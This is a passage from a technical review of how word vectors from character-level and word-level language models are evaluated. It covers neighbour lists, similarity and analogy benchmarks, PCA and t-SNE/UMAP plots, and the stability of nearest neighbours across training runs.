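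The filter left about 10,000 words, which is also the size of Kim's vocabulary. Kim's published lists are therefore comparable to the right-hand column. Nobody reading them can tell whether *though* and *nevertheless* would still be near *while* if the candidates included 50,000 rarer strings. With a letter-based network, the check would have been cheap. Vania and Lopez's much larger vocabulary probably accounts for part of their gloomier conclusion. (The match isn't exact, because the Penn Treebank is so small that many of Kim's 10,000 words occur only a handful of times.)

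Frequency affects word-level models too. Faruqui and colleagues cite a rule, fitted by other researchers to lookup-table vectors, that the average frequency rank of a word's 1,000 nearest neighbours is about 1,000 × (the word's own rank)^0.17. That gives about 2,200 for the 100th most common word and about 4,800 for the 10,000th, so removing rare candidates will tend to change a rare word's neighbour list more than a common word's. Frequency still matters in current subword models. Schiekiera and colleagues compared each model's internal similarities with the word associations it produced when prompted, and the correlation was 0.37 for the least frequent third of their nouns and 0.47 for the most frequent third.

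### Scores by frequency band

Vylomova, Cohn and colleagues (2016), in *Word Representation Models for Morphologically Rich Languages in Neural Machine Translation*, divided the query words into six bands by how often they occurred in training, rather than choosing one cut-off. Their networks were translation models, not language models, and translated Russian, Romanian and Estonian into English, but they built word vectors from letters in the same two ways as Ling's and Kim's models. For each query word, the researchers took the 20 nearest neighbours from the whole training vocabulary.

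They had no dictionary of synonyms, so they made one by translating each word into English and back. The probability that e′ is a synonym of e is

p(e′ | e) = Σ_f p(f | e) p(e′ | f)

where f runs over English words. The five most probable words became the reference synonyms, and a query counted as a success if at least one of them was among its 20 neighbours. For Russian, Vylomova and colleagues also measured how often the neighbours shared the query's lemma (its dictionary form) and how many grammatical features they had in common. The table shows four of the six bands.

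| Russian score | Model | 0–4 times | 5–9 times | 20–50 times | Over 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym found | Word table | – | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| | Letters, LSTM | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| | Letters, convolution | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Same lemma | Word table | – | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| | Letters, LSTM | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| | Letters, convolution | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
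| Same grammar | Word table | – | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| | Letters, LSTM | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| | Letters, convolution | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The word table finds synonyms best for frequent words, and the convolutional network finds them best for rare ones. I think much of the network's advantage on rare words comes from spelling rather than meaning. Russian has many forms of the word for *dog*, while English has only *dog* and *dogs*, so translating into English and back makes different case forms of the same Russian noun count as synonyms. These forms share most of their letters, which helps a letter-based network find them. The lemma scores fit this explanation, since the convolutional network retrieves other forms of the same word several times as often as the word table does. To separate spelling from meaning, the researchers would have had to remove words with the query's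 lemma from the reference synonyms.

The grammar scores also need care. A pair of words gets credit for every feature on which they agree, including features that neither has, so even the worst model scored 0.72. Vylomova and colleagues give no score for random neighbours for comparison. For words seen at least five times, they also merged each letter-based vector with a trained vector for the individual word, keeping the larger value in each coordinate, so only the first column measures the letter-based vectors alone.

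The difference between the two networks is clearer in the invented Russian words than in the averages. For *nemeckosť*, roughly "German-ness", the convolutional network returned four forms of the adjective *German* and the noun for a German person. The LSTM returned the nouns for ingratitude, informality, unthinkableness, incompetence and illiteracy, all of which end in *-osť*. The convolutional network mostly matched the beginning of the word, while the LSTM matched both ends and gave little weight to the middle.

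### Comparing the lists with edit distance

Neither study measured how well spelling alone would have done. To get that baseline, a researcher can rank the same candidate words by edit distance from each query, take the same number of neighbours, and check which words appear only in the network's list.

*Germany* makes a convenient example. Treat the ten words in Char2Vec's two lists as the entire vocabulary, and define spelling similarity as 1 − (edits / length of the longer word), a normalisation that *Unsupervised discovery of morphologically related words based on orthographic and semantic similarity* also uses. *German*, *germans* and *germano* are one edit away and score 0.86. *Germaine* scores 0.75, *germain* 0.71, and *germanies* and *germaniae* 0.67. *Poland* and *france* score 0.29 and *spain* 0.14. Edit distance would therefore pick the first five. Sorting each list into the cells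 of the form-meaning grid gives:

| List | Similar spelling, related meaning | Similar spelling, unrelated meaning | Different spelling, related meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance alone | german, germans | germano, germaine, germain | none |
| Char2Vec, whole vocabulary | germanies, germaniae | germaine, germain, germano | none |
| Char2Vec, frequent words | german, germans | none | poland, spain, france |

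Char2Vec's unfiltered list shares three of its five words with the edit-distance list and has the same count in every cell. It contains no evidence of meaning that spelling couldn't have supplied. In the filtered list, *german* and *germans* still prove nothing, but *poland*, *spain* and *france* do. (A proper baseline for that row would rank all 10,000 frequent words, and it still wouldn't reach *poland*, which is five edits away, when *many* is only three.)

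A full test would do this for several hundred queries chosen in advance and report the share of neighbours in each cell. Edit distance produces many ties. *Man*, for example, has dozens of neighbours at one edit, so any list of five is arbitrary, and averaging over the tied words is better.

An even simpler test pairs each query with two words, one with a related meaning and a different spelling, and one with a similar spelling and an unrelated meaning. The score is how often the related word has the higher cosine similarity to the query. *Infection* could be paired with *disease* and *inflection*, and *currency* with *money* and *concurrency*. Edit distance scores 0% by construction, and guessing scores 50%. All six words are nouns, so part of speech doesn't help distinguish the options. The two options should also be about equally common, but *money* is much more common than *concurrency*.

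Researchers have run parts of this test. *Word-Level Representation From Bytes For Language Modeling* (2022) measured how cosines from a byte-level model correlated with several kinds of edit distance. The correlation was strong for a distance based on matching and transposed letters, and the model placed *live* and *liver* suspiciously close together. To interpret such a correlation, we need to know how strongly human similarity ratings correlate with edit distance. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) measured this for whole sentences. Human ratings correlated with edit distance at −0.25, and BERT's similarities for the same pairs at −0.50. Some correlation is legitimate because sentences that mean the same often share words, but BERT's was twice as strong as that of the human ratings.

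The correlation depends on which word pairs are scored. In *Multi-view Recurrent Neural Acoustic Word Embeddings* (2016), fewer than 2% of all pairs of training words were under five edits apart. A correlation over random pairs therefore mostly compares words that look very different, and is weak evidence about the top of a neighbour list.

*Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) is the closest recent work to a full test, though it examines networks that process words as images. It scores one-edit lookalikes, plural partners and related meanings separately. It also uses an untrained network as a baseline, which edit distance can't provide. That network already had a one-edit lookalike among its ten nearest neighbours 33% of the time, purely from overlapping shapes. Among the trained networks, success with spelling did not predict success with meaning. DINOv2 retrieved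 lookalikes readily but never placed a capital among its country's ten nearest neighbours, whereas DINOv3's two largest versions did so for 60% of countries. An untrained copy of Kim's or Ling's network would make an equally useful baseline, since pooling over letters already groups *his* with *this* before any training.

### Objections to the similarity benchmarks

Human ratings depend on what the raters think they are rating. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) point out in *SimLex-999* that WordSim-353 scores *coffee* and *cup* higher than *car* and *train*. WordSim-353's instructions were also to treat antonyms as similar, so a model that puts *decreased* next to *increased* is right by that standard. In response, Hill and colleagues asked 500 people to judge how close two words are to being synonyms, and warned them that *car* and *tyre* are related but not very similar. On that benchmark,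 putting *decreased* next to *increased* should count against the model. The disagreement over opposites in earlier sections is therefore partly about which benchmark to use.

Raters also disagree with each other, which limits how high a meaningful score can be. On WordSim-353, the average correlation between two raters is 0.61, and one model had reached 0.71 by 2012. Hill and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison is arguably with a single rater's agreement with everyone else's average, which is 0.76. SimLex-999 left more room for improvement in 2014, when models scored well below its inter-rater agreement of 0.67, but that room has mostly gone. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that vectors from a large language model reached 0.71 with cosine and 0.77 with a rank-based measure. Among the older baselines, FastText scored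 highest on a relatedness benchmark, at 0.75, but none exceeded 0.58 on SimLex-999.

The ratings are noisiest for Rare Words, the benchmark on which letter-based models look most competitive. Pilehvar, Kartsaklis and colleagues (2018) estimated in *CARD-660* that two Rare Words raters agree at only about 0.40. The raters gave *tricolour* and *flag* 5.80 but *tricolor* and *flag* 0.71. The scores of 0.388 for the word-level model and 0.282 for Char2Vec therefore measure agreement with very noisy ratings.

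Pilehvar and colleagues built a replacement with 660 word pairs and eight expert raters, whose agreement was 0.89 after they rechecked their outlying scores. They deliberately included lookalikes with unrelated meanings, such as *infection* and *inflection*. FastText reached a rank correlation of 0.20. When they used Pinter's character LSTM to supply vectors for words missing from two sets of word-level vectors, the rank correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.36 for one set and from 0.27 to 0.30 for the other, but the Pearson correlation fell for both. They conclude that a word's characters may not be a reliable guide to its meaning, and give *honeymoon* as an example.

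Faruqui and colleagues list further faults in the benchmarks, which average about 780 pairs, have no separate portion for tuning, and rarely come with significance tests, so small differences between models mean little. They also ignore multiple senses of a word. WordSim-353 rates *bank* and *money* at 8.5, which penalises a model whose vector for *bank* reflects the riverbank sense. Scores correlate weakly with performance on practical tasks such as parsing. Finally, vectors trained for a particular task, such as labelling nouns, may rightly treat *cat* and *man* as alike. This last point applies to every language model in this literature, since they were trained only to predict the next word. But if a low score is unfair because the vectors were never meant to encode similarity of meaning, a sensible neighbour list isn't evidence that they do.

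Faruqui and colleagues recommend testing vectors on practical tasks instead. *Just Rank* (2022) offers a compromise that suits neighbour lists better, keeping only highly similar pairs and checking how well a model ranks them. Across more than 60 models, this measure matched performance on ten practical tasks more closely than the usual correlation did. The older benchmarks are still in use. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025), for example, applies SimLex-999, WordSim-353 and MEN to seven current embedding models.

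### Objections to analogies

Analogy questions have the form "*a* is to *a\** as *b* is to what?" The usual method adds the vector difference a\* − a to b and picks the word with the highest cosine similarity to the result, excluding the three words in the question. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found that without this exclusion the method returned *b* itself in 93% of cases.

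Linzen then ignored *a* and *a\** and returned the nearest neighbour of *b*. For plurals this was right 70% of the time, because the nearest neighbour of *banana* tends to be *bananas*. Even moving in the opposite direction to the supposed plural step was right 45% of the time. He used word-level vectors, but shared spelling gives a letter-based network another reason to put *bananas* next to *banana*, so its syntactic analogy score could be high without any consistent plural direction. Char2Vec's 52.5% should be compared with Linzen's baseline, which Cao and Rei don't report.

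Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, agree that the standard test is broken but deny that the regularities are an illusion. Leaving vector lengths aside, they split the score for the right answer *b\** into three parts:

b · b\* + (a\* − a) · (b\* − b) + (a\* − a) · b

Only the middle term measures whether the two steps are parallel, and in word2vec the first term, the similarity of *b* and *b\**, is much larger. The replacement score compares the steps between correct pairs, such as France to Paris and China to Beijing, with the steps between shuffled pairs, such as France to Beijing and China to Paris. It is the probability that two correct steps are more parallel than two shuffled ones, so 0.5 is chance. Word2vec scored 0.85 for inflections such as plurals, 0.68 for derived words, 0.56 for facts such as capitals and 0.54 for relations such as synonymy.

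Word-level vectors therefore encode grammatical relations consistently, but semantic ones only slightly better than chance. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that later models are also generally worse at semantic analogies than at syntactic ones. So a low semantic score is partly due to the test, but that can't explain why Char2Vec solved 2.5% of the questions when a word-level model trained on the same text solved 33.9%. Fournier and colleagues did not test a model that builds its vectors from letters. Their shuffling method would suit such a model well because it keeps the same words and changes only how they are paired. A network that had only learned that plurals end in *-s* would gain nothing from the similarity between *banana* and *bananas* alone.

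## Drawing word vectors in two dimensions

Neighbour lists and similarity scores require someone to pick words first, whereas a plot can show the whole vocabulary at once, with each word as a point. But plotting a word means reducing its vector to two numbers, and each drawing method loses different information. The letter filters in Kim and colleagues' large model, for example, produce vectors of 1,100 numbers.

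### Principal component analysis

The simplest method is principal component analysis (PCA), and de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, trace its use for plots back to a 1960 paper on the shells of 48 turtles. It resembles choosing the angle from which to photograph a cloud of points so that they look as spread out as possible:

1. Subtract the average vector from every vector, so that the centre of the cloud is at zero.
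2. Find the direction along which the points vary most, and then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most.
3. Use each point's position along these two directions as its coordinates on the page.
4. Report the share of the total variance that the two directions hold.

In matrix terms, the directions are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σ (x_i − x̄)(x_i − x̄)ᵀ

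where x̄ is the average of the n vectors. Each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its direction, so the share kept is (λ₁ + λ₂) / Σλ.

Here are six invented words with three numbers each. Their average vector is (5, 5, 5).

| Word | Original vector | After centring | Position on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 7, 5) | (3, 2, 0) | (3, 2) |
| B | (8, 3, 5) | (3, −2, 0) | (3, −2) |
| C | (2, 7, 5) | (−3, 2, 0) | (−3, 2) |
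| D | (2, 3, 5) | (−3, −2, 0) | (−3, −2) |
| E | (5, 5, 7.5) | (0, 0, 2.5) | (0, 0) |
| F | (5, 5, 2.5) | (0, 0, −2.5) | (0, 0) |

In this example the coordinates are uncorrelated, so the directions of greatest variance are the original axes. The squared values add up to 36 on the first axis, 16 on the second and 12.5 on the third. PCA keeps the first two, which account for 52/64.5, or 81%, of the variance. This puts E and F at the same point in the plot, although they are 5 units apart in the original three dimensions and each is only 4.4 from the other four words. The plot therefore shows E's most distant word as its nearest. After centring, the cosine similarity of E and F is −1.

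PCA is also sensitive to the stretching that makes cosines unreliable. If the third coordinate is multiplied by 1.2, its squared values add up to 18, which is more than the sum for the second. PCA then plots the first and third axes, so E and F move apart, while A merges with B and C merges with D. Training often leaves such a stretch undetermined, so two networks with identical predictions can produce different plots.

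The share of variance is often much lower than 81% in real data. De Bodt's team plotted 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each a vector of 768 numbers from a language model, and two directions captured 6.6% of the variance. For 23,800 mouse brain cells, two directions captured 49.1%. A high share can also be misleading, because it can come mostly from one oversized coordinate, as in GPT-2, or from word frequency, in which case the plot largely separates common words from rare ones.

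Projecting points onto a plane with PCA can bring them closer together but never push them apart, so two groups that are separate on the plot are also separate in the full space.

### The plot of letter sequences

Kim and colleagues plotted letter sequences instead of words. They took every sequence that occurs in at least two words of the vocabulary, ran it through the filters and pooling, and applied PCA to the results. They coloured a sequence red if it begins with the start-of-word marker, blue if it ends with the end-of-word marker, orange if it contains a hyphen and grey otherwise. The colours form distinct regions, and they conclude that the model learns to tell prefixes, suffixes and other sequences apart. They add that the model is particularly sensitive to hyphens, presumably because a hyphen is a strong clue to a word's part of speech.

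The separation is real, because PCA cannot create a gap and did not use the colours, but its cause is less clear. The network receives the start and end markers as ordinary characters, so each colour depends on whether the input contains a start marker, an end marker or a hyphen. A program could colour the plot by searching for those three characters, without knowing any English. Any network that retains some information about which characters it has read will also tend to separate the colours.

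"Prefix" has a broader meaning than usual in this plot. It includes the *un* of *unhappy*, but also the *ban* of *banana* and the *qu* of *queen*, so the plot doesn't show whether the filters found morphemes.

The plot does support the claim that word boundaries are a large source of variation in the pooled vectors. This could help the model, since English affixes sit at the edges of words. But the boundary markers are also very common (two of the five three-character runs in *while* include one), so they could produce a prominent difference even with random filters. Kim and colleagues do not report the share of variance or show the same plot for an untrained network.

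Two changes would make the plot much more informative. One is to remove the markers and check whether *ing* and *ness* are still separate from *str* and *qu*. If they are, the letters themselves must be responsible. The other is to keep the markers and colour genuine prefixes, such as *un* and *dis*, differently from accidental ones, such as *ban*.

### How t-SNE and UMAP place the points

PCA often draws separate groups on top of each other. Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025), in *Cluster and then Embed*, generated 5,000 points in ten dimensions, in ten well-separated clusters that were all equally far apart. On a PCA plot the clusters overlapped heavily. A geometric reason is that eleven points can all be the same distance from each other in ten dimensions, but only three can on a page. The 2008 paper that introduced t-SNE, republished in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2023), calls a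 closely related difficulty the crowding problem.

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, gives up on preserving all distances and concentrates on keeping neighbours together. It first turns the distances from each point i into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

Here d_ij is the distance between points i and j in the original space, and the sum runs over all points except i. The algorithm sets each point's width σ_i separately so that its probabilities have the perplexity the user chose, usually between 5 and 50. Perplexity is 2^H, where H is the entropy of the probabilities in bits, and is roughly the number of neighbours a point has. If 30 other words each have a probability of 1/30, the perplexity is 30. A language model's perplexity is calculated in a similar way, but here the user sets the value, so a lower one doesn't mean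 a better result.

The algorithm averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and divides by the number of points, which gives one value p_ij per pair. It then defines a matching value for the page:

q_ij = (1 + D_ij²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + D_kl²)⁻¹

where D is the distance on the page and the sum runs over all pairs. Starting from random positions, t-SNE moves the points step by step to reduce Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij). A pair attracts when p is larger than q and repels when q is larger than p. The total is heavily affected by true neighbours that end up far apart, and much less by unrelated points that end up close together.

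The formula for q also opens gaps between groups. A pair that should be 1% as similar as two points on the same spot would be 2.1 apart on the page with a bell curve exp(−D²), but 9.9 apart with t-SNE's formula. Moderately different words therefore land far apart, which relieves the crowding but makes groups look more distinct.

*UMAP* (2018) introduced the main alternative to t-SNE. The method links each point to its nearest neighbours in a weighted graph, then arranges the graph on the page so that linked points are close. Its main setting is the number of neighbours. According to de Bodt and colleagues, UMAP pulls linked points together more strongly than t-SNE does, so its clusters look tighter.

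Both methods improve a layout in small steps, and different starting positions can lead to different final layouts. If the starting positions are random, the random seed affects the picture. Both methods also use straight-line distance by default, whereas the neighbour lists in character-level papers use cosine similarity. Unless the researcher switches to cosine or first scales every vector to length 1, the plot and the lists show different neighbourhoods.

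### What to read from the picture

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, ran t-SNE on data whose true shape they knew. Two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, came out about the same size, because t-SNE expands dense regions and shrinks sparse ones. They also plotted three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed these distances well, but with 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried did. They also found that 500 random points in 100 dimensions appeared to form dramatic clusters at a perplexity of 2.

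| Feature of the plot | PCA | t-SNE or UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Two points close together | may be far apart in the full space | often true neighbours |
| Two points far apart | at least that far apart in the full space | unreliable |
| A gap between two groups | real | may be exaggerated or false |
| Distance between two groups | a minimum for the true distance | often meaningless |
| Size of a group | its spread in two directions only | meaningless in t-SNE, unreliable in UMAP |
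| Position along an axis | a known mix of the original coordinates | no meaning |

Researchers often ignore these limits. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers that used such plots and found no reason given for the choice of method in 44% of them. They consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for comparing the distances between clusters, their densities or how well known classes separate. The last limit applies here because researchers colour plots of word vectors by part of speech to judge how well those classes separate.

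### Exaggerated clusters

Earlier work had proved that t-SNE draws clusters when the data contain sufficiently clear ones. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) studied the reverse, whether a clustered plot implies clustered data. They measured clustering with the silhouette score. For each point, the score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the rest of its own group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. A score of 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no separation.

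They proved that for any dataset split into groups, and any factor between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" dataset whose silhouette score is the original score multiplied by that factor, but which has exactly the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity. So a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0.

The proof relies on a simple property of the formula for p(j|i). Add a constant c to every squared distance, and each exponential becomes

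exp(−(d² + c) / 2σ²) = exp(−c / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and the probabilities don't change. Suppose a word has one neighbour at distance 1 and another at distance 2. Adding c = 100 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 4 to 101 and 104, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.20. The second neighbour was twice as far away as the first and is now 1.5% farther, but t-SNE assigns the same probabilities in both cases.

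The order of the neighbours stays the same in the impostor data, which is a partial defence of t-SNE. The effect does not change which words are nearest to *germany*, but it can badly mislead a reader about whether country names form a distinct group.

Bergam and colleagues also proved the converse, that t-SNE can draw nearly identical datasets very differently. For any two plots that t-SNE can produce, there are two datasets that produce them and whose squared distances differ by as small a percentage as one likes. This happens when all points are almost equally far apart. When they changed the squared distances among 200 such points by no more than about 1%, t-SNE gave strikingly different plots. High-dimensional vectors are often close to equally far apart, as the random 300-dimensional points in the discussion of hubs were.

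A single extra point can also hide clusters. In one experiment, 400 points formed two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed them clearly until the researchers added one point at the overall average. That point was a hub, the nearest neighbour of most other points, so t-SNE pulled everything towards it and the two clusters disappeared. PCA's plot barely changed. Hubs can also occur naturally in word vectors, so it would be worth checking for them before concluding from a shapeless plot that a model has learned no groups.

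The effect was weaker but still large with real text. The researchers represented 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics as vectors from the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 such points halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not damage the plot, because t-SNE absorbed them into the existing clusters.

That second result reflects another theorem. For large datasets, t-SNE cannot draw a point farther from all the others than about 3.3 times their width, however far away it is in the data. In practice the gap seldom exceeded 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart while t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. This seems to contradict Jeon and colleagues, who list finding outliers among the tasks that suit t-SNE. Their definition of the task includes spotting points that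 don't clearly belong to any cluster, which explains part of the difference. For points that are simply very far away, the theorem and the experiments favour PCA.

In the same tests, UMAP also produced nearly the same clusters for real and impostor data and was unstable on almost equidistant points. Adding a single point affected it less, however. The theorems cover only t-SNE. The cluster theorems prove that misleading datasets exist, but they do not show how often plots of real word vectors are misleading.

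### How much of a neighbourhood fits on a page

A further result applies to every drawing method. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, ask when a layout can put every pair of neighbours closer than some distance r and every other pair at least r apart. This is impossible on a page if, for example, a hub has six neighbours that are not neighbours of each other, because at most five points can be closer than r to the hub and still at least r from one another.

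They prove that, for almost all possible patterns of neighbours among n points, a layout in ordinary space needs at least n/15 − 1/4 dimensions to meet this condition. For 10,000 words, that is more than 660 dimensions. Bergam and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that any layout in a fixed number of dimensions must misrepresent neighbourhoods in almost all inputs.

"Almost all" here counts every possible pattern of neighbours equally, and in a typical pattern each word is a neighbour of about half the vocabulary. Real neighbour lists have perhaps ten words. Snoeck and colleagues also studied patterns in which every point has the same small number of neighbours. The number of dimensions most of these patterns need still grows with the number of points, but very slowly. For 10,000 words with ten neighbours each, their formula gives a minimum of about 1.5 dimensions, which a flat plot already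 meets. So the theorem doesn't prove that a flat plot of a 10,000-word vocabulary is unfaithful, and the only way to find out is to count how many neighbours the plot preserves.

### Plots as a source of hypotheses

De Bodt and colleagues, a group of 21 researchers that includes developers of both kinds of method, argue that these plots are useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, although critics have compared them to reading tea leaves. They mention a map of biomedical abstracts that revealed clusters of retracted papers. Plots also expose errors in data, such as duplicates and wrong labels, and let readers examine a dataset that few of them would download. The group says researchers should then test what they notice on the original vectors, because a two-dimensional plot cannot settle a claim about the data.

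I find this persuasive, and it suits Kim and colleagues' plot, which they drew to better understand what the filters learn. The prominence of hyphens suggests that the network uses them as a sign of part of speech. A test would compare hyphenated adjectives such as *computer-aided* with hyphenated nouns such as *passer-by*. Both contain a hyphen, so the hyphen alone could not explain a consistent difference between them.

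*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), which covers biology, chemistry, physics and business, reports that researchers often use dimensionality-reduction plots to confirm ideas as well as to explore data, in ways that may produce spurious readings. It also finds that they use linear methods such as PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP.

### Checks that make a plot usable

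For PCA, the first check is the share of variance kept, which takes no extra work to compute. If variance were spread evenly over 768 dimensions, two of them would hold 0.3%. The plot of the Wikipedia paragraphs keeps 6.6%, which is far more, but it still leaves out 93% of the variation.

To check a plot made by any method, a researcher can count how many of each word's ten nearest neighbours in the full space are still among its ten nearest on the page. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a random layout would keep about 0.1% of them. A plot that keeps 20% is much better than chance, but on average eight of a word's ten nearest neighbours on the page are not among its ten nearest in the full space. De Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets and found that t-SNE kept the most neighbours, while PCA and a related distance-preserving method kept the overall distances best.

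When a coloured plot shows no clusters, the fault may lie in the vectors, the settings or the layout. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, separate these by examining the neighbour graph that t-SNE or UMAP builds before it draws anything. They compute two numbers for each point:

- Precision is the share of the point's links, counted by weight, that go to points with the same label.
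- Recall is the share of all points with the same label to which it has a link.

Suppose a noun has 15 equally strong links, 12 of them to other nouns, in a vocabulary with 100 other nouns. Its precision is 12/15 = 0.80 and its recall is 12/100 = 0.12. A higher perplexity or number of neighbours adds links, which tends to raise recall and lower precision. If both are low at every setting, no layout will show the nouns as a group. If both are high and the plot still shows a jumble, the problem is the layout. These scores also depend on the labels. In the plot of letter sequences, high precision for "prefixes" could mean only that the graph links sequences that contain the start marker.

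Several seeds and several settings show which features of a t-SNE or UMAP plot are accidents of one run. When Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on points along a knotted curve, a perplexity of 2 produced an unbroken circle twice and three different broken shapes, while a perplexity of 50 gave the same picture every time. Agreement between runs isn't enough, though. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) points out that on some datasets the layouts are extremely stable even though they are fitting noise. (Changing the plot's seed is also a different test from training the language model again, which can move the vectors themselves.)

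Shuffling the labels guards against seeing groups in random colours. The researcher keeps the points in place, reassigns the colours at random many times, and checks whether the real colours are better separated than the shuffled ones. This helps most with small groups, where a few neighbouring points of the same colour can look like a cluster. The plot of letter sequences would probably pass easily because the markers do affect the vectors, but passing wouldn't show whether a group reflects spelling or something deeper.

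The most useful check on that plot is to draw the same one for an untrained network. The researcher gives a copy of the model random weights, runs the same letter sequences through it, and plots the result with the same method and colours. If the red and blue points are already apart, the design and the markers explain at least part of the separation, and only the difference between the two plots can count as something the network learned. Precision, or the silhouette score in the full space, would measure that difference.

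## Small and noisy training data

Training moves a network's vectors for common words much further from their random starting values than its vectors for rare words. Kim's and Ling's groups both drew their English neighbour lists from models trained on about a million words, and in a text of that size most distinct words are rare. Some of the printed neighbours could therefore be due to chance, either in the starting values or in which documents were in the corpus.

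### Few occurrences, few updates

A network processes its text in batches and adjusts its weights after each one. Papadimitriou and Prince point out that, in a lookup table, a word's vector is adjusted only when the word appears in the current batch. Kim and colleagues' batches for the Penn Treebank hold 20 sequences of 35 words, or 700 words. The training text has 929,000 words according to TIB's *Penn Tree Bank*, an online catalogue entry, so one pass takes about 1,330 batches and the full 25 passes take about 33,000. A word that makes up 1% of the text is in almost every batch, so its vector is adjusted about 33,000 times, compared with at most 50 times for a word that occurs twice.

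If training barely changes a word's vector, its nearest neighbours remain mostly random. Kim and colleagues start every parameter at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05. Two random vectors of 650 numbers have a cosine close to 0, with a typical deviation of 1/√650 ≈ 0.04, and the nearest of 10,000 others would have a cosine of only about 0.15. Different starting values would give a different ten nearest words. This may be how *nazi* and *joints* became neighbours of *unconditional* in Vania and Lopez's word table.

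A letter-based network doesn't store a separate vector for each word. Every word in every batch adjusts the same filters and highway layers, so even the vector of a word that occurs twice is shaped by 23 million word readings, nearly all of them of other words. A rare word's vector is therefore close to what the network would compute if the word had never appeared in training, which is an estimate based on spelling. That estimate is good for *computer-guided* and poor for *hhs*. A few occurrences of *hhs* can't easily correct it, because the weights that would have to change are also used for *his*, which is far more common.

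### Measuring stability

Stability is the share of a word's nearest neighbours that stays the same when a researcher trains the model again. If two lists of n words have m words in common, the two usual measures are

overlap = m / n

Jaccard index = m / (2n − m)

For the same pair of lists, the Jaccard index is usually the lower number.

Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, use the overlap between lists of ten. Their example comes from word2vec, which they trained three times on the same *New York Times* arts articles (about 690,000 words), with a new random start each time:

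| Run | Ten nearest neighbours of *international* |
|---|---|
| 1 | metropolitan, national, egyptian, rhode, society, debut, folk, reinstallation, chairwoman, philadelphia |
| 2 | ballet, metropolitan, bard, chicago, national, state, exhibitions, society, whitney, rhode |
| 3 | national, ballet, metropolitan, institute, glimmerglass, egyptian, intensive, jazz, state, exhibitions |

Runs 1 and 2 share *metropolitan*, *national*, *rhode* and *society*, so their overlap is 4/10 = 40% and their Jaccard index is 4/(20 − 4) = 0.25. Runs 1 and 3 share three words and runs 2 and 3 share five, so the average overlap across the three pairs is 40%. Two random lists from this vocabulary of about 10,500 words would overlap by about 0.1% on average, so the model has clearly learned something about *international*. But only *metropolitan* and *national* are in all three lists, and a researcher who had trained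 the model once could not have distinguished them from the other eight words.

Wendlandt and colleagues also trained word2vec and GloVe ten times each on the training portion of the Penn Treebank, the same text that Kim's group used. For word2vec, rare words were generally less stable than common ones, while words of medium frequency ranged from very unstable to very stable. Even words that occurred 100 to 200 times were often unstable.

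In a larger analysis, they predicted stability from properties of the word, the text and the method, using 27.8 million comparisons between sets of vectors. Frequency alone explained less than 1% of the variation, and they conclude it is a minor factor. This seems to contradict the argument about updates, but the analysis included only the 2,521 words that occur in all seven of their text collections, which leaves out most rare words. It also included comparisons between different texts and different methods, where neighbour lists disagree for other reasons. The two largest weights in the fitted model were for how early a word first appears in the training text, which could partly reflect frequency, since a rare word tends to appear late.

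Unstable neighbours need not harm a model's predictions, so a model can have good perplexity and unreliable neighbour lists. Wendlandt and colleagues gave their word vectors to a part-of-speech tagger, whose accuracy was 85.0% with the vectors frozen and 95.5% when training could adjust them. Training generally changed the vectors of unstable words more than those of stable words.

### The length of the list

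A stability score depends on how many neighbours the researcher compares. Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, tested this with word2vec, GloVe and fastText, using 16 runs on shuffled copies of Wikipedia in each of seven languages. The study ranked 1,000 words per language from most to least stable for each number of neighbours, then correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the number of neighbours does not affect the ranking.

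| List lengths compared | word2vec | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 10 and 50 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 2 and 50 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

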